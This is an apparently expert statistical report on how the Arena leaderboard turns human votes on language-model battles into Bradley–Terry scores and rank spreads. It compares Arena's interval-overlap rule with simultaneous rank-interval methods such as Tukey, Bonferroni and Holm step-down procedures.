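If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, as assumed so far, any connected set of battles leads to the same scores in the long run. In practice the formula almost certainly fails to some degree, if only because users ask about different things. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding and half are about writing. On coding prompts, the odds are 4 to 1 that model A beats model B, and 4 to 1 that B beats model C. On writing prompts, all three are equal. The formula holds exactly within each half. Over all prompts, A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time. From these two rates, the formula predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time, but the true figure is 72%.

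When no set of scores can match all the win rates, the fit gives more weight to pairs with more battles. For example, suppose three models form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and the number of votes is unlimited.

| Share of battles: A–B, B–C, C–A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | All level |
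| 80%, 10%, 10% | +29 | −29 | 0 | A, C, B |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | +29 | −29 | B, A, C |

The users' preferences are the same in every row, and only the sampling rule differs. In the second and third rows, score intervals from ordinary formulas would narrow toward zero width around these scores as votes accumulated, and the ranking would look completely certain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when the statistical model is wrong, different sampling policies can produce different rankings from the same preferences, however large the sample.

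A perfect three-way cycle is an extreme case, and smaller departures from the formula move the scores less. But in the crowded middle of Arena's table, where three points can separate models eight places apart, even a small shift could change a model's rank.

### Reweighting and its cost

The analyst can make the result independent of the sampling rule by choosing in advance how much each pair should count. LMSYS chose to count all pairs equally, and this report defines a true score the same way. The analyst does this with inverse-probability weighting, which gives each vote a weight of one divided by the probability that the platform would choose that pair. In the second row of the table above, each A–B vote gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and every other vote a weight of 10. Each pair then has the same total weight, and the three models get equal scores again. If the sampling rule depends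 on earlier votes, the analyst uses the probability that applied at the time of the battle. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an outside study of Arena data, uses the same weights for its win counts.

Weighting costs precision. Suppose a new model has fought 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another, all three are about equally strong, and the opponents' scores are already known. Without weights, the rule of thumb gives the new model a margin of 681/√1,000, or ±21.5 points. With equal weight for the two opponents, half of the estimate rests on just 100 battles. For K such opponents, with n_j battles against opponent j, the weighted data are worth only

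K² / Σ_j (1/n_j)

evenly spread battles. Here that is 4/(1/900 + 1/100) = 360, and the margin grows to ±35.9 points.

If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, weighting has no benefit, because the unweighted fit estimates the same scores more precisely. If the formula fails, the unweighted fit has an error that does not shrink as votes accumulate, whereas the extra noise from weighting does shrink. The case for weighting is therefore stronger on leaderboards with more votes.

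Weighted votes also need a different formula for the standard errors. In the last example, the 1,000 votes have a total weight of 2,000. An analyst who treated the weights as extra votes would report a margin of ±15.2 points, less than half the correct figure. The remedy is the "sandwich" variance, which LMSYS adopted in its founding paper:

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

H = Σ_t w_t · p_t · (1 − p_t) · x_t x_tᵀ

J = Σ_t w_t² · (y_t − p_t)² · x_t x_tᵀ

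Each sum runs over the battles t, where w_t is the weight and p_t is the fitted probability that the first model wins. The result y_t is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and x_t has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. The analyst fixes the level of the scores before inverting H. H measures how sharply the votes determine the scores, and J measures how much the results scatter around the fitted probabilities. If all the weights are 1, there are no ties and the formula holds, then J is close to H and the variance reduces to the electrical resistance.

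Sandwich standard errors allow for a wrong model but leave the scores unchanged, and only the weights change what the scores estimate. For the cycle in the table above, an unweighted fit with sandwich standard errors would still put A first under one sampling rule and B first under another.

Arena has used its current method since 23 July 2025. Until then, according to Arena, it computed its intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scores to many random resamples of the votes. It switched to a closed formula that gave very similar intervals with a fraction of the computation. It also introduced what it called an improved scheme, which weights battles "inversely proportionally to how frequently they appear". Arena reported that this weighting widened the intervals, and it expected more ties in the ranking.

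LMArena later released its ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, and described the reweighting as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly. This is a little misleading, because having few battles does not bias a Bradley–Terry score downwards, and reweighting cannot supply the missing information. Reweighting changes how much each battle influences the scores when the Bradley–Terry formula does not fit. The company did not specify in either announcement whether the weights are based on how often the pair was compared or how often each model appeared. If each vote is weighted by one over the pair's comparison count, a pair with three battles affects the fit as much as a pair with 3,000.

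Arena now says that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". This requires two conditions that Arena does not fully meet. First, every pair of models must have some chance of meeting, since no weight can make up for a pair with no votes, but Arena retired many models before their later rivals existed. Second, the votes for different pairs must come from the same mix of prompts. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles, and it found that these votes lean towards longer and harder prompts, coding and instruction following. Models retired before then have no votes from these battles. Neither problem would matter if the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right for every kind of prompt, with the same scores throughout. Otherwise, Arena's scores partly reflect which models were on the site at the same time.

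### The rule of thumb against Arena's published margins

The table compares the rule with Arena's text leaderboard for the week ending 6 September 2026, as reproduced in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The last column is explained below.

| Place | Votes | Published margin | 681/√N | 590/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,906 | ±11 | ±12.6 | ±10.9 |
| 8 | 5,125 | ±9 | ±9.5 | ±8.2 |
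| 20 | 7,668 | ±7 | ±7.8 | ±6.7 |
| 12 | 18,090 | ±5 | ±5.1 | ±4.4 |
| 1 | 27,189 | ±5 | ±4.1 | ±3.6 |
| 4 | 60,103 | ±4 | ±2.8 | ±2.4 |
| 2 | 72,099 | ±4 | ±2.5 | ±2.2 |

The rule works well up to about 20,000 votes. The published margins are slightly narrower than it predicts for models with few votes, and clearly wider for models with many. The second-placed model has 72,099 votes but a margin of ±4, which the rule predicts for about 29,000. The late-2026 table quoted earlier shows the same pattern. Its first model had a margin of ±10, where the rule predicts ±10.4, and its sixth had ±3, where the rule predicts ±2.3.

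Ties probably explain the narrower margins. The rule treats every vote as a win or a loss, but a tie between equal models scores exactly the predicted one half, so it adds no scatter. If a quarter of votes are ties, the sandwich formula gives a margin of 590/√N. For the two models with the fewest votes, that is ±10.9 and ±8.2, close to the published ±11 and ±9.

The wider margins at the other end could have several causes, and the published figures cannot separate them:

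- Reweighting may cost the most for long-serving models, which have thousands of battles against some opponents and a handful against others.
- Long-serving models may also have met many much weaker opponents, and those battles carry less information.
- Arena may fix the scale by a reference whose own uncertainty enters every margin.
- Arena's fit also estimates the effects of answer style and, since May 2026, of a model's position on the screen and of earlier answers by the same developer. Each additional effect can take some precision away from the scores.

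The pattern looks like an extra error that does not shrink as a model's own vote count grows. The formula √((590/√N)² + 2.8²) matches, to the nearest point, ten of the 13 text-leaderboard margins that IT之家 lists. But the constant 2.8 points was chosen to fit the margins, so the formula only describes the pattern.

Reweighting by pair could have widened the margins much more. A model with 1,000 battles against each of 60 opponents and ten against each of 60 others has 60,600 battles. With equal weight for every opponent, these would give only as much precision as about 2,400 battles, and the model's margin would be about ±14 points. No model with around 60,000 votes has a published margin close to that, so either the actual counts are more even than in this example or Arena's weights are less extreme.

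A model's margin also depends on its strength relative to its opponents. On the front-end coding leaderboard of the same week, the first model had 1,199 votes and a margin of ±24, compared with a predicted ±19.7. It was 109 points ahead of third place, so most of its battles were probably quite one-sided. If its typical opponent was 200 points weaker, p(1 − p) falls to 0.18 and the predicted margin rises to ±23.0.

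In the sample output that LMArena published with Arena-Rank, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85, and its interval runs from 1117.61 to 1130.53. Arena-Rank sets the interval at 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score and does not adjust it for the number of models in the table.

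## How Arena turns score intervals into a rank spread

Arena ranks models by comparing their score intervals. It treats the order of two models as settled if one's interval is entirely above the other's, and as uncertain if the intervals overlap. Arena has used this rule since early 2024, but it has changed how it presents the result.

### From plain ranks to tied ranks

The first leaderboard, which LMSYS published in May 2023, simply numbered the models by Elo rating, with Vicuna 13B on top at 1169. In its founding paper of March 2024, LMSYS proposed a rank that allows for error. The method starts from a joint confidence set C, a region that contains the true scores of all the models together with probability at least 1 − α. Within that region, the score of model m ranges from a lowest value, inf C_m, to a highest value, sup C_m. The approximate rank is

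R_m = 1 + #{m′ : inf C_m′ > sup C_m}

where # means "the number of". If the region does contain the true scores, every model counted here is truly better than m, so R_m is the best rank that m could have. With probability at least 1 − α, no model in the table gets an R_m worse than its true rank. Swapping the lowest and highest values gives a matching guarantee that no model looks better than it is.

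Both guarantees require the joint region, which LMSYS built from a chi-squared approximation. With 45 models, such a region extends about 7.8 standard errors either side of each score, four times as far as an ordinary 95% interval. LMSYS plotted both kinds of interval for 213,576 past votes and acknowledged that ranking technically requires the wider kind. In its simulations with up to 20 models, the ordinary intervals covered the true scores about 95% of the time, though this result applies to individual scores rather than ranks.

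The site used the same formula as the paper. According to a note dated 29 March in the leaderboard code (LMSYS, 2024), one model ranks above another only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. But the code takes those bounds from each model's separate 95% interval, and these intervals lack the joint coverage that the paper's guarantee requires.

The resulting tables did not number ties in the usual way. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from autumn 2025 gives the top ten text models the ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, although the model after a four-way tie for first would normally be ranked fifth. The fifth model was ranked 2 because only one interval lay wholly above its own. The fourth model scored just one point higher, 1441 to 1440, but it had 14,644 votes to the fifth model's 40,052, so its interval was wider and overlapped the leader's, which gave it a share of first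 place.

Having fewer votes could even reverse the order of two scores. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of Arena's table from 25 June 2025, shows this:

| Provider | Score | Votes | Upper end of interval | Displayed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 1373 | 3,895 | 1382 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | 1375 | 19,430 | 1379 | 13 |

Two other models had intervals that began at 1380 and 1381, entirely above the DeepSeek model's interval but not entirely above the MiniMax model's. The MiniMax model, which had a lower score and a fifth as many votes as the DeepSeek model, therefore ranked two places higher.

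### Raw rank and rank spread

LMArena announced the current format on 14 November 2025. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its place in the list of scores, with no ties. Next to it stands the rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the score intervals allow. If model m has a score interval from L_m to U_m, the two ends are

best rank of m = 1 + #{m′ : L_m′ > U_m}

worst rank of m = 1 + #{m′ ≠ m : U_m′ > L_m}

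The best rank is the number the site used to display as the rank, and the worst rank is new. Arena's own version of the second formula omits the condition m′ ≠ m. If applied literally, it counts the model itself, because the upper end of the model's interval is above the lower end, and every worst rank comes out one too large.

The leaderboard evidently leaves the model out. These are the first four rows from Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), a copy of the table of 11 February 2026:

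| Raw rank | Model | Score | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1505±10 | 1–2 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503±9 | 1–2 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1486±4 | 3–3 |
| 4 | Grok 4.1 (thinking) | 1475±4 | 4–7 |

Gemini 3 Pro's interval runs from 1482 to 1490. Two other models have upper ends above 1482, so its worst rank is 1 + 2 = 3, as the table shows. The count excludes Gemini 3 Pro itself, whose own upper end is also above 1482 and would raise the result to 4.

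Arena said it made the change because the new ranks would be easier to interpret and would reflect statistical uncertainty more accurately. It describes the best rank as the optimistic case, where a model's true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom of its own. The worst rank assumes the reverse.

The new format is an improvement. Applied to the June 2025 table, it gives the DeepSeek model a raw rank of 14 and a spread of 13–17. The MiniMax model gets a raw rank of 15 or 16, because its rounded score equals another model's, and a spread of 11–23. Having few votes now gives it a wide spread instead of a better rank. The rule is also simple enough that anyone can recompute the spreads from the printed scores and margins, except where rounding makes a comparison too close to decide.

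Zhang's Worst-Best Rank method uses the same two counts, but it first widens the score intervals to allow for the number of items, which Arena does not do.

### How strict the rule is for one pair

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and their estimated scores have independent errors with standard errors σ_A and σ_B. Their 95% intervals fail to overlap when the estimated gap exceeds 1.96 · (σ_A + σ_B). But the standard error of the gap is only √(σ_A² + σ_B²), because independent errors partly cancel. Measured in standard errors of the difference, the rule therefore needs a gap of

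1.96 · (σ_A + σ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

The table shows how often the rule produces a false separation, which means it ranks one of these equal models above the other. The vote ratios are based on the assumption that standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes.

| Ratio of standard errors | Ratio of votes | Gap needed, in standard errors of the difference | False separations |
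|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.77 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.63 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.48 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 2.31 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.15 | 3.2% |
| Very large | Very large | 1.96 | 5% |

For a single pair of models with similar vote counts, the overlap rule is much stricter than readers might expect from the 95% label. This helps if the main worry is announcing a false lead, but the rule also misses more real leads. If the true gap is 2.8 standard errors of the difference, an ordinary 5% test detects it about 80% of the time, and the overlap rule about 51% of the time. With equal vote counts, the rule needs twice as many votes as the ordinary test to separate two models with the same estimated gap.

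The changing error rate is harder to defend. A comparison between a newcomer and a long-serving model is more likely to produce a false separation than one between two long-serving models, only because the vote counts are unequal. The effect is moderate on the text leaderboard. In the late-2026 table, the first model's margin was ±10 and the sixth's was ±3, which gives a false separation rate of about 1.5% for two equally good models. That is below 5% but more than twice the rate for two models with equal margins.

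### A whole table of models

A leaderboard compares every model with every other, so even a small error rate per pair can make an error somewhere likely. The next table assumes all the models are equally good and have equal, independent errors. Its last column gives the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false separation on the leaderboard.

| Models | Pairs | Expected false separations | Chance of at least one |
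|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.06 | 4% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 18 | 153 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 45 | 990 | 5.5 | 77% |

The last column depends on how far apart the highest and lowest estimated scores are. All the intervals have the same width, so at least one pair doesn't overlap if and only if those two scores are more than 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. Among 45 estimates of the same true score, this happens about 77% of the time.

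With equal, independent errors, 77% is the highest possible chance of at least one false separation among 45 models. A false separation occurs when the rule puts model i above model j although i is truly no better. For this to happen, i's error must exceed j's by at least 3.92 standard errors plus j's true lead. The chance that any two of the 45 errors are at least 3.92 standard errors apart is 77% whatever the true scores are, so the chance of a false separation can't be higher. When the models differ, it is lower, because true gaps often keep models in the right order despite such errors. A true lead of one standard error of the difference cuts the chance of a false separation for that pair from 0.6% to about 0.008%.

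Arena's scores span hundreds of points, so most pairs of models have almost no risk of a false separation. The risk is concentrated among models with close scores. On the late-2026 leaderboard, 18 models were within five points of each other. If they were all equally good, with equal and independent errors in their scores, the chance of a false separation among those 18 alone would be the 33% shown in the table.

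The rank spread does not guarantee marginal coverage either. If 45 models are equally good, each has a true rank of 1. The spread for a model chosen in advance misses that rank whenever any of the other 44 has an interval wholly above its own. This happens about 6% of the time, and would happen about 19% of the time with 427 equally good models.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, describe a method that does guarantee marginal coverage. They test whether a model is worse than each of the others and whether it is better, splitting the 5% error rate equally between the two directions. In each direction, they use Holm's procedure, which controls the family-wise error rate by requiring the strongest evidence for the first separation and slightly less for each later one. The number of models found significantly better sets the top of the rank interval, and the number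 found significantly worse sets the bottom. With 45 models, the first separation in either direction requires a gap of about 3.25 standard errors of the difference, compared with 2.77 under Arena's rule when the two models' standard errors are equal.

Neuhof and Benjamini also define coverage more strictly when models tie. If 45 models are equally good, any of them could occupy any place from 1 to 45, and the interval must contain all of those places. By that standard, Arena's spread would fail for a given model about 12% of the time, because a false separation on either side counts as a failure.

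Deriving ranks from score intervals can still be better than some alternatives, such as resampling the data many times and recording how each model's rank varies. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations of benchmark scores, intervals from a resampling method of this kind covered the true ranks about 98% of the time when no models tied, but only 66% when some did. Their own method covered them about 98% of the time even with ties.

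### The position of zero

The error rates above assume that the errors in two models' scores are independent. Where the analyst sets the zero of the scale partly determines whether this is roughly true. That choice changes the score intervals, which are the only input to the overlap rule.

In the earlier example, A and B had 10,000 battles against each other, and B and C had 400. Suppose A's estimated score is 10 points above B's.

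| Convention | Margin for A | Margin for B | Gap needed to separate A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score fixed | 0 | ±6.8 | 6.8 |
| Scores sum to zero | ±12.2 | ±11.6 | 23.8 |
| C's score fixed | ±34.7 | ±34.0 | 68.7 |

A and B are resolved under the first convention, but their intervals overlap under the other two, even though the votes are the same. When C is the reference, both margins include the uncertainty about C. This uncertainty shifts the scores of A and B together, so it has no bearing on which is better, but the overlap rule counts it twice. A 95% interval for the difference between A and B has a margin of 6.8 points under every convention.

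A leaderboard with hundreds of well-connected models is much less sensitive than this if its scores sum to zero, and the rates calculated above hold approximately. Fixing the score of one reference model instead is riskier. Suppose all the models, including the reference, have equally large and independent errors before the analyst fixes the scale. Two ordinary models then need a gap of 3.92 standard errors of the difference to separate, and the rule falsely separates two equally good models about once in 11,000 cases. If one of the two is the reference model, its interval has no width, so the threshold drops to 1.96 standard errors and the false separation rate rises to 5%.

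In its founding paper, LMSYS fixed the first model's score at zero. LMArena does not specify a convention for setting the zero point in its announcement of Arena-Rank, the software behind the current leaderboard, or in the package's description. The 1,000 points that Arena adds to every score do not reveal the convention, because adding a constant after the fit does not change the margins. In LMArena's sample output for the package, the top ten models have variances between 9.2 and 65.7, so none of them is a reference with zero error, but a lower-ranked model could be.

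Arena's published margins for models with many votes are wider than their vote counts explain, and error in a shared reference is one possible cause. If it is the main cause, the overlap rule wrongly separates two equally strong models with many votes considerably less often than the 0.6% calculated for a pair with equal, independent errors.

### Ties between models that the rule separates

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. This conflicts with its rule for comparing score intervals, as an example with three hypothetical models shows.

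| Model | Score interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1515–1525 | 1–2 |
| B | 1504–1520 | 1–3 |
| C | 1499–1509 | 2–3 |

A's interval lies wholly above C's, so the rule puts A ahead of C. Yet both spreads include second place, so Arena's definition counts A and C as tied. A comes second only if B is better than A, and C comes second only if B is worse than C. Both can't be true, so A and C can't share second place in any ordering. Zhang made the same mistake about Luck and Manning in the quarterback rankings.

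The real leaderboard also has models that are tied by Arena's definition even though the overlap rule puts one ahead of the other. In the copy from February 2026, Grok 4.1 had a rank spread of 5–10 and its thinking version had one of 4–7, so the two were tied. But Grok 4.1's best rank of 5 means that four models had score intervals wholly above its own. Three of these were the top three models. The fourth must have been the thinking version, because the lower end of its interval, 1471, was the highest among the models ranked fourth to seventh.

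If two models' rank spreads have no place in common, their score intervals do not overlap. If the spreads share a place, the score intervals may or may not overlap, so the reader has to compare the intervals to find out whether Arena's rule separates the two models.

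## Building rank intervals that hold for all models at once

Arena builds its rank spreads from score intervals that each allow for error in only one model's score, so there is no stated probability that all the spreads contain the true ranks. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2021) presents a method from economics, developed to rank places and school systems, for building rank intervals that do have such a probability. For a leaderboard, the method needs an estimated score for each model and an estimate of how the errors in those scores vary together. A Bradley–Terry fit supplies both.

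### From score differences to rank intervals

A model's rank depends only on which other models have higher scores, so the method works with differences between scores. For K models with estimated scores ŝ_1 to ŝ_K, it has four steps:

1. For every pair, compute the estimated difference d_ij = ŝ_i − ŝ_j and its standard error se_ij = √(V_ii + V_jj − 2V_ij), where V is the estimated covariance matrix of the scores.
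2. Find the critical value c. This is the number that the largest standardised error over all pairs, max |d_ij − (s_i − s_j)| / se_ij, exceeds with a probability of only 5%.
3. Give each difference the interval d_ij ± c · se_ij. If the interval excludes zero, i and j are a resolved pair, and the model with the higher estimate ranks above the other.
4. Set the best rank of i at 1 plus the number of models resolved as better than i. Set its worst rank at K minus the number resolved as worse.

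With probability at least 95%, no standardised error exceeds c, so every interval contains its true difference and every resolved pair is in the true order. When this happens, every model that step 4 counts as better or worse than i really is, so the true rank of i lies between its two limits, for all K models at once.

One example in the paper ranks five areas of the United States by upward mobility, a measure of how well children do compared with their parents.

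| Area | Estimate | Standard error | 95% simultaneous rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

Trenton is about ten standard errors below Linton and ten above Albany, so both pairs are resolved. It is within one standard error of Gordon and of Jordan, which leaves those pairs unresolved. With one model resolved above it and one below, Trenton's best rank is 1 + 1 = 2 and its worst is 5 − 1 = 4. Jordan resembles a model with few votes. Its estimate is well above Albany's, but the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, so Jordan could still be last.

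*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) gives a shortcut to the same intervals. An item's interval starts at its place in the list minus the number of items ahead that are not resolved from it, and ends at its place plus the number of such items behind it. Trenton is third, with Gordon unresolved ahead and Jordan unresolved behind, so its interval is again 2–4.

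Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the construction to Bradley–Terry scores from Arena votes. They let each model's score vary with features of the prompt, such as its length, and produce rank intervals for a given kind of prompt. They prove that the joint coverage holds as the number of votes grows, as long as the set of models stays fixed and battles connect all of them, directly or through other models.

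The intervals also remain valid when models tie. If several models are equally good, each one's interval contains every rank the tied models could occupy, again with a joint probability of at least 95%. If all the models are equal, this probability is exactly 95% in large samples, so the method is no more cautious than necessary. When the models differ clearly, coverage can approach 100%, because errors too small to reverse a large gap don't make an interval miss the true rank.

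Working with differences also means the results don't depend on where the analyst puts the zero of the scale. Choosing a different reference model changes V but not d_ij or se_ij. In the earlier three-model example, the overlap rule separated A from B under only one of three conventions. Their 10-point gap is 2.9 standard errors of the difference under all three conventions, which exceeds the Bonferroni critical value of 2.39 for three pairs, so A and B are a resolved pair under all of them.

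### How large the critical value must be

With 45 models there are 990 pairs, and the largest of 990 standardised errors will usually be far above 1.96. There are three common ways to find c.

The Bonferroni correction allows each pair an error probability of 0.05/990, which gives c ≈ 4.05. It is valid however the errors depend on one another, but it makes c slightly larger than necessary because errors tend to occur together in pairs that share a model. For example, if model A's score is too high, it is too high in all 44 of A's comparisons.

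The studentized range accounts for this overlap. John Tukey used it in 1953 to compare every pair in a set of averages. It describes how far apart the highest and lowest of K estimates will be if all K true values are the same and the errors are independent and equally large. For 45 models it gives c ≈ 3.94. Al Mohamad and colleagues point out that the joint confidence level is exactly 95% under these conditions, and that no other method that gives all differences equally wide intervals can make them shorter at that level. Anthony Hayter proved in 1984 that the same value still gives a joint confidence level of at least 95% when the standard errors differ, as long as the errors are independent.

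The third way is simulation, which the *csranks* software package uses (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024). The program draws K random errors from a normal distribution with covariance matrix V. It computes |Z_i − Z_j| / se_ij for every pair, where Z_i is the error drawn for model i, and keeps the largest. It repeats this many times and sets c to the 95th percentile of these maxima. Unlike the studentized range, this method allows for unequal vote counts and correlated scores. With 1,000 draws and 45 models, c has a standard error of about 0.04, so it is worth running many more draws.

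The next table applies these critical values to two models with 10,000 votes each on a leaderboard of 45. It uses the earlier rule of thumb that each score has a standard error of 347/√N points, and it assumes the errors are independent.

| Rule | Gap needed, in standard errors of the difference | Gap needed, in Arena points | Joint 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test of one pair chosen in advance | 1.96 | 10 | No |
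| Overlap of ordinary score intervals (Arena) | 2.77 | 14 | No |
| Differences, studentized range | 3.94 | 19 | Yes |
| Differences, Bonferroni | 4.05 | 20 | Yes |
| Overlap of widened score intervals (Zhang) | 4.61 | 23 | Yes |
| Overlap of ranges from the joint region in LMSYS's founding paper | 11 | 54 | Yes |

For these two models, moving from Arena's rule to the studentized range raises the required gap by about 40%, which takes twice as many votes to offset. The required gap grows slowly as the leaderboard adds models. For Arena's 427 models and 90,951 pairs, the Bonferroni critical value is 5.01.

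Zhang's method has the same guarantee but needs a larger gap here, because it compares the ends of score intervals and so ignores that independent errors partly cancel. Mogstad and colleagues prove that rank intervals built from score differences are never wider than those built from jointly valid score intervals if there are only two items or if all the standard errors are equal. In their simulations, the rank intervals built from score intervals contained the true ranks almost 100% of the time and were in some cases nearly twice as long as those built from differences.

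Score intervals can still do better for some pairs. Zhang's threshold falls from 4.61 towards 3.26 standard errors of the difference as the two models' standard errors become more unequal, and it drops below 3.94 when one model's standard error is more than about four times the other's. This happens when one model has about 17 times as many votes as the other, which does occur on Arena. Mogstad and colleagues show that score intervals cannot have this advantage for every pair at once.

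No critical value makes a ranking informative when the scores are too close together for the amount of data. Mogstad and colleagues ranked 741 areas of the United States and found much narrower intervals near the top and bottom than in the middle. This was because the estimates were further apart at the two ends, where the standard errors were not especially small. Arena scores are also further apart at the ends, with many models crowded in the middle of the table. Among 397 small neighbourhoods around Seattle, which form 78,606 pairs, even ordinary tests with no correction found significant differences in at most 30.2% of pairs.

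### Four models under two rules

Simultaneous intervals are usually wider than Arena's rank spreads but can be narrower. The leaderboard below is invented and has independent errors. By the rule of thumb, a standard error of 2 points corresponds to about 30,000 votes and one of 8 points to about 1,900.

| Model | Score | Standard error | Ordinary 95% score interval | Arena's rank spread | Simultaneous rank interval |
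|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 2 | 1496.1–1503.9 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| B | 1492.5 | 2 | 1488.6–1496.4 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| C | 1490 | 8 | 1474.3–1505.7 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| D | 1470 | 2 | 1466.1–1473.9 | 4 | 3–4 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction for six pairs, which gives c ≈ 2.64. The two rules agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on the other two:

| Pair | Gap | Standard error of the difference | Gap Arena's rule needs | Gap Bonferroni needs |
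|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.5 | 2.83 | 7.84 | 7.46 |
| C and D | 20 | 8.25 | 19.6 | 21.8 |

Arena's rule adds the two margins, so it requires a gap of 1.96 × (2 + 2) = 7.84 points between A and B. The simultaneous method multiplies the standard error of the difference by 2.64, which requires a gap of only 7.46. The actual gap is 7.5 points, so only the simultaneous method ranks A above B. As a result, A's worst possible rank improves from 3 to 2, and B can no longer be first.

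For C and D, Arena's threshold is lower than the simultaneous method's. C's standard error is four times D's, so it accounts for nearly all of the error in the difference, and adding the margins exaggerates that error much less than it does for A and B. Arena's threshold is therefore 2.38 standard errors of the difference, compared with 2.77 for A and B. The simultaneous method's threshold is 2.64 for both pairs. C and D are 2.43 standard errors apart, so Arena's rule separates them, but the simultaneous method does not and allows that C could be last and D third.

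Arena's rule is therefore strict with two well-measured models and more lenient when one is a newcomer, while the simultaneous method applies the same standard to every pair. A and B benefit from the simultaneous method only because the table is small. With equal, independent errors, Arena's rule effectively requires a critical value of 2.77, while the studentized range gives 2.73 for five models and 2.85 for six. On a leaderboard of 45 models, the simultaneous intervals would be at least as wide as Arena's for every model.

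That comparison could change if error in a shared reference model widens Arena's published margins, because such an error cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The full covariance matrix would show whether this happens, but the margins on the website are not enough to tell.

### Resolving more pairs in later rounds

The method so far uses a single critical value for every pair. Once it has resolved some pairs, a lower value may be enough for the rest. The best-known way to lower it is Holm's step-down method, which Neuhof and Benjamini use for one model at a time. Applied to a whole leaderboard of 45 models, Holm's method sorts the 990 pairs by the size of their standardised gap. The largest gap must exceed the Bonferroni critical value for 990 pairs, the next must exceed the value for 989, and so on until one fails. If 700 pairs have passed, the next needs a gap of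 only 3.76 standard errors instead of 4.05.

To see why this is allowed, suppose m of the pairs consist of equally strong models. Until the method wrongly separates one of these pairs, all m remain to be separated, so the threshold is at least as strict as the Bonferroni value for m pairs. The chance that any of the m pairs passes that value is at most 5%.

This argument covers only the mistake of separating two models that are exactly equal. A leaderboard can also put two unequal models in the wrong order. If no two models are exactly equal, m is zero and the argument guarantees nothing about the order. Mogstad and colleagues therefore control the chance of making either mistake, called the mixed directional family-wise error rate. They cite a 1980 paper by Juliet Shaffer showing that ordinary step-down methods do not control it in general.

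The solution is to treat "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as separate claims, which gives 1,980 claims to test for 45 models. When the data establish that A is better, the method removes that claim from the list but keeps the opposite one, because accepting that one could still be a mistake. The first threshold is again 4.05, but the list shrinks by a smaller proportion each time. After 700 claims are established, the Bonferroni threshold is 3.95, so most of the gain from Holm's method is lost.

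The four-model example shows how much these details can matter. All three versions resolve A above B, A above D and B above D. They differ over C and D, whose gap is 2.43 standard errors:

| Method | First threshold | Threshold for C and D | Result for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm on six pairs, direction ignored | 2.64 | 2.39 | Resolved, but without a general guarantee about direction |
| Holm on twelve one-sided claims | 2.64 | 2.54 | Not resolved |
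| Step-down on twelve claims, simulated thresholds | 2.51 | 2.38 | Resolved |

The third row shows the procedure that Mogstad and colleagues recommend. Its simulated thresholds are lower because the comparisons of A, B and D with C all share the large error in C's score. This makes them so closely correlated that together they carry much less risk of a mistake than three independent comparisons would. The final intervals are 1–2 for A, 2–3 for B, 1–3 for C and 4 for D. Each is at least as narrow as Arena's spread, and they have 95% simultaneous coverage.

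These gains are often modest. In one simulation of 50 areas, the step-down method shortened the average interval for the top area from about 8 places to 7. The method helps most when a pair narrowly misses the first threshold, as C and D do here.

The correction can be reduced further because the pairs are logically linked. If A is better than B, then C cannot be equal to both of them. So after one success among three models, at most one of the two remaining equalities can be true, but Holm's method still corrects for two. On a leaderboard of 45 models, one success lowers the largest possible number of true equalities from 990 to 946, because at most 44 models can still all be equal. The reduction grows as the data split the models into more groups.

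Methods that use such links face the same problem with direction. In *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017), Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet argue that the existing refinements of Tukey's method are unsuitable for rank intervals. They propose an iterative version that starts with Tukey's comparisons and uses the results of each round in the next. Its intervals are never longer than Tukey's at the same joint confidence level.

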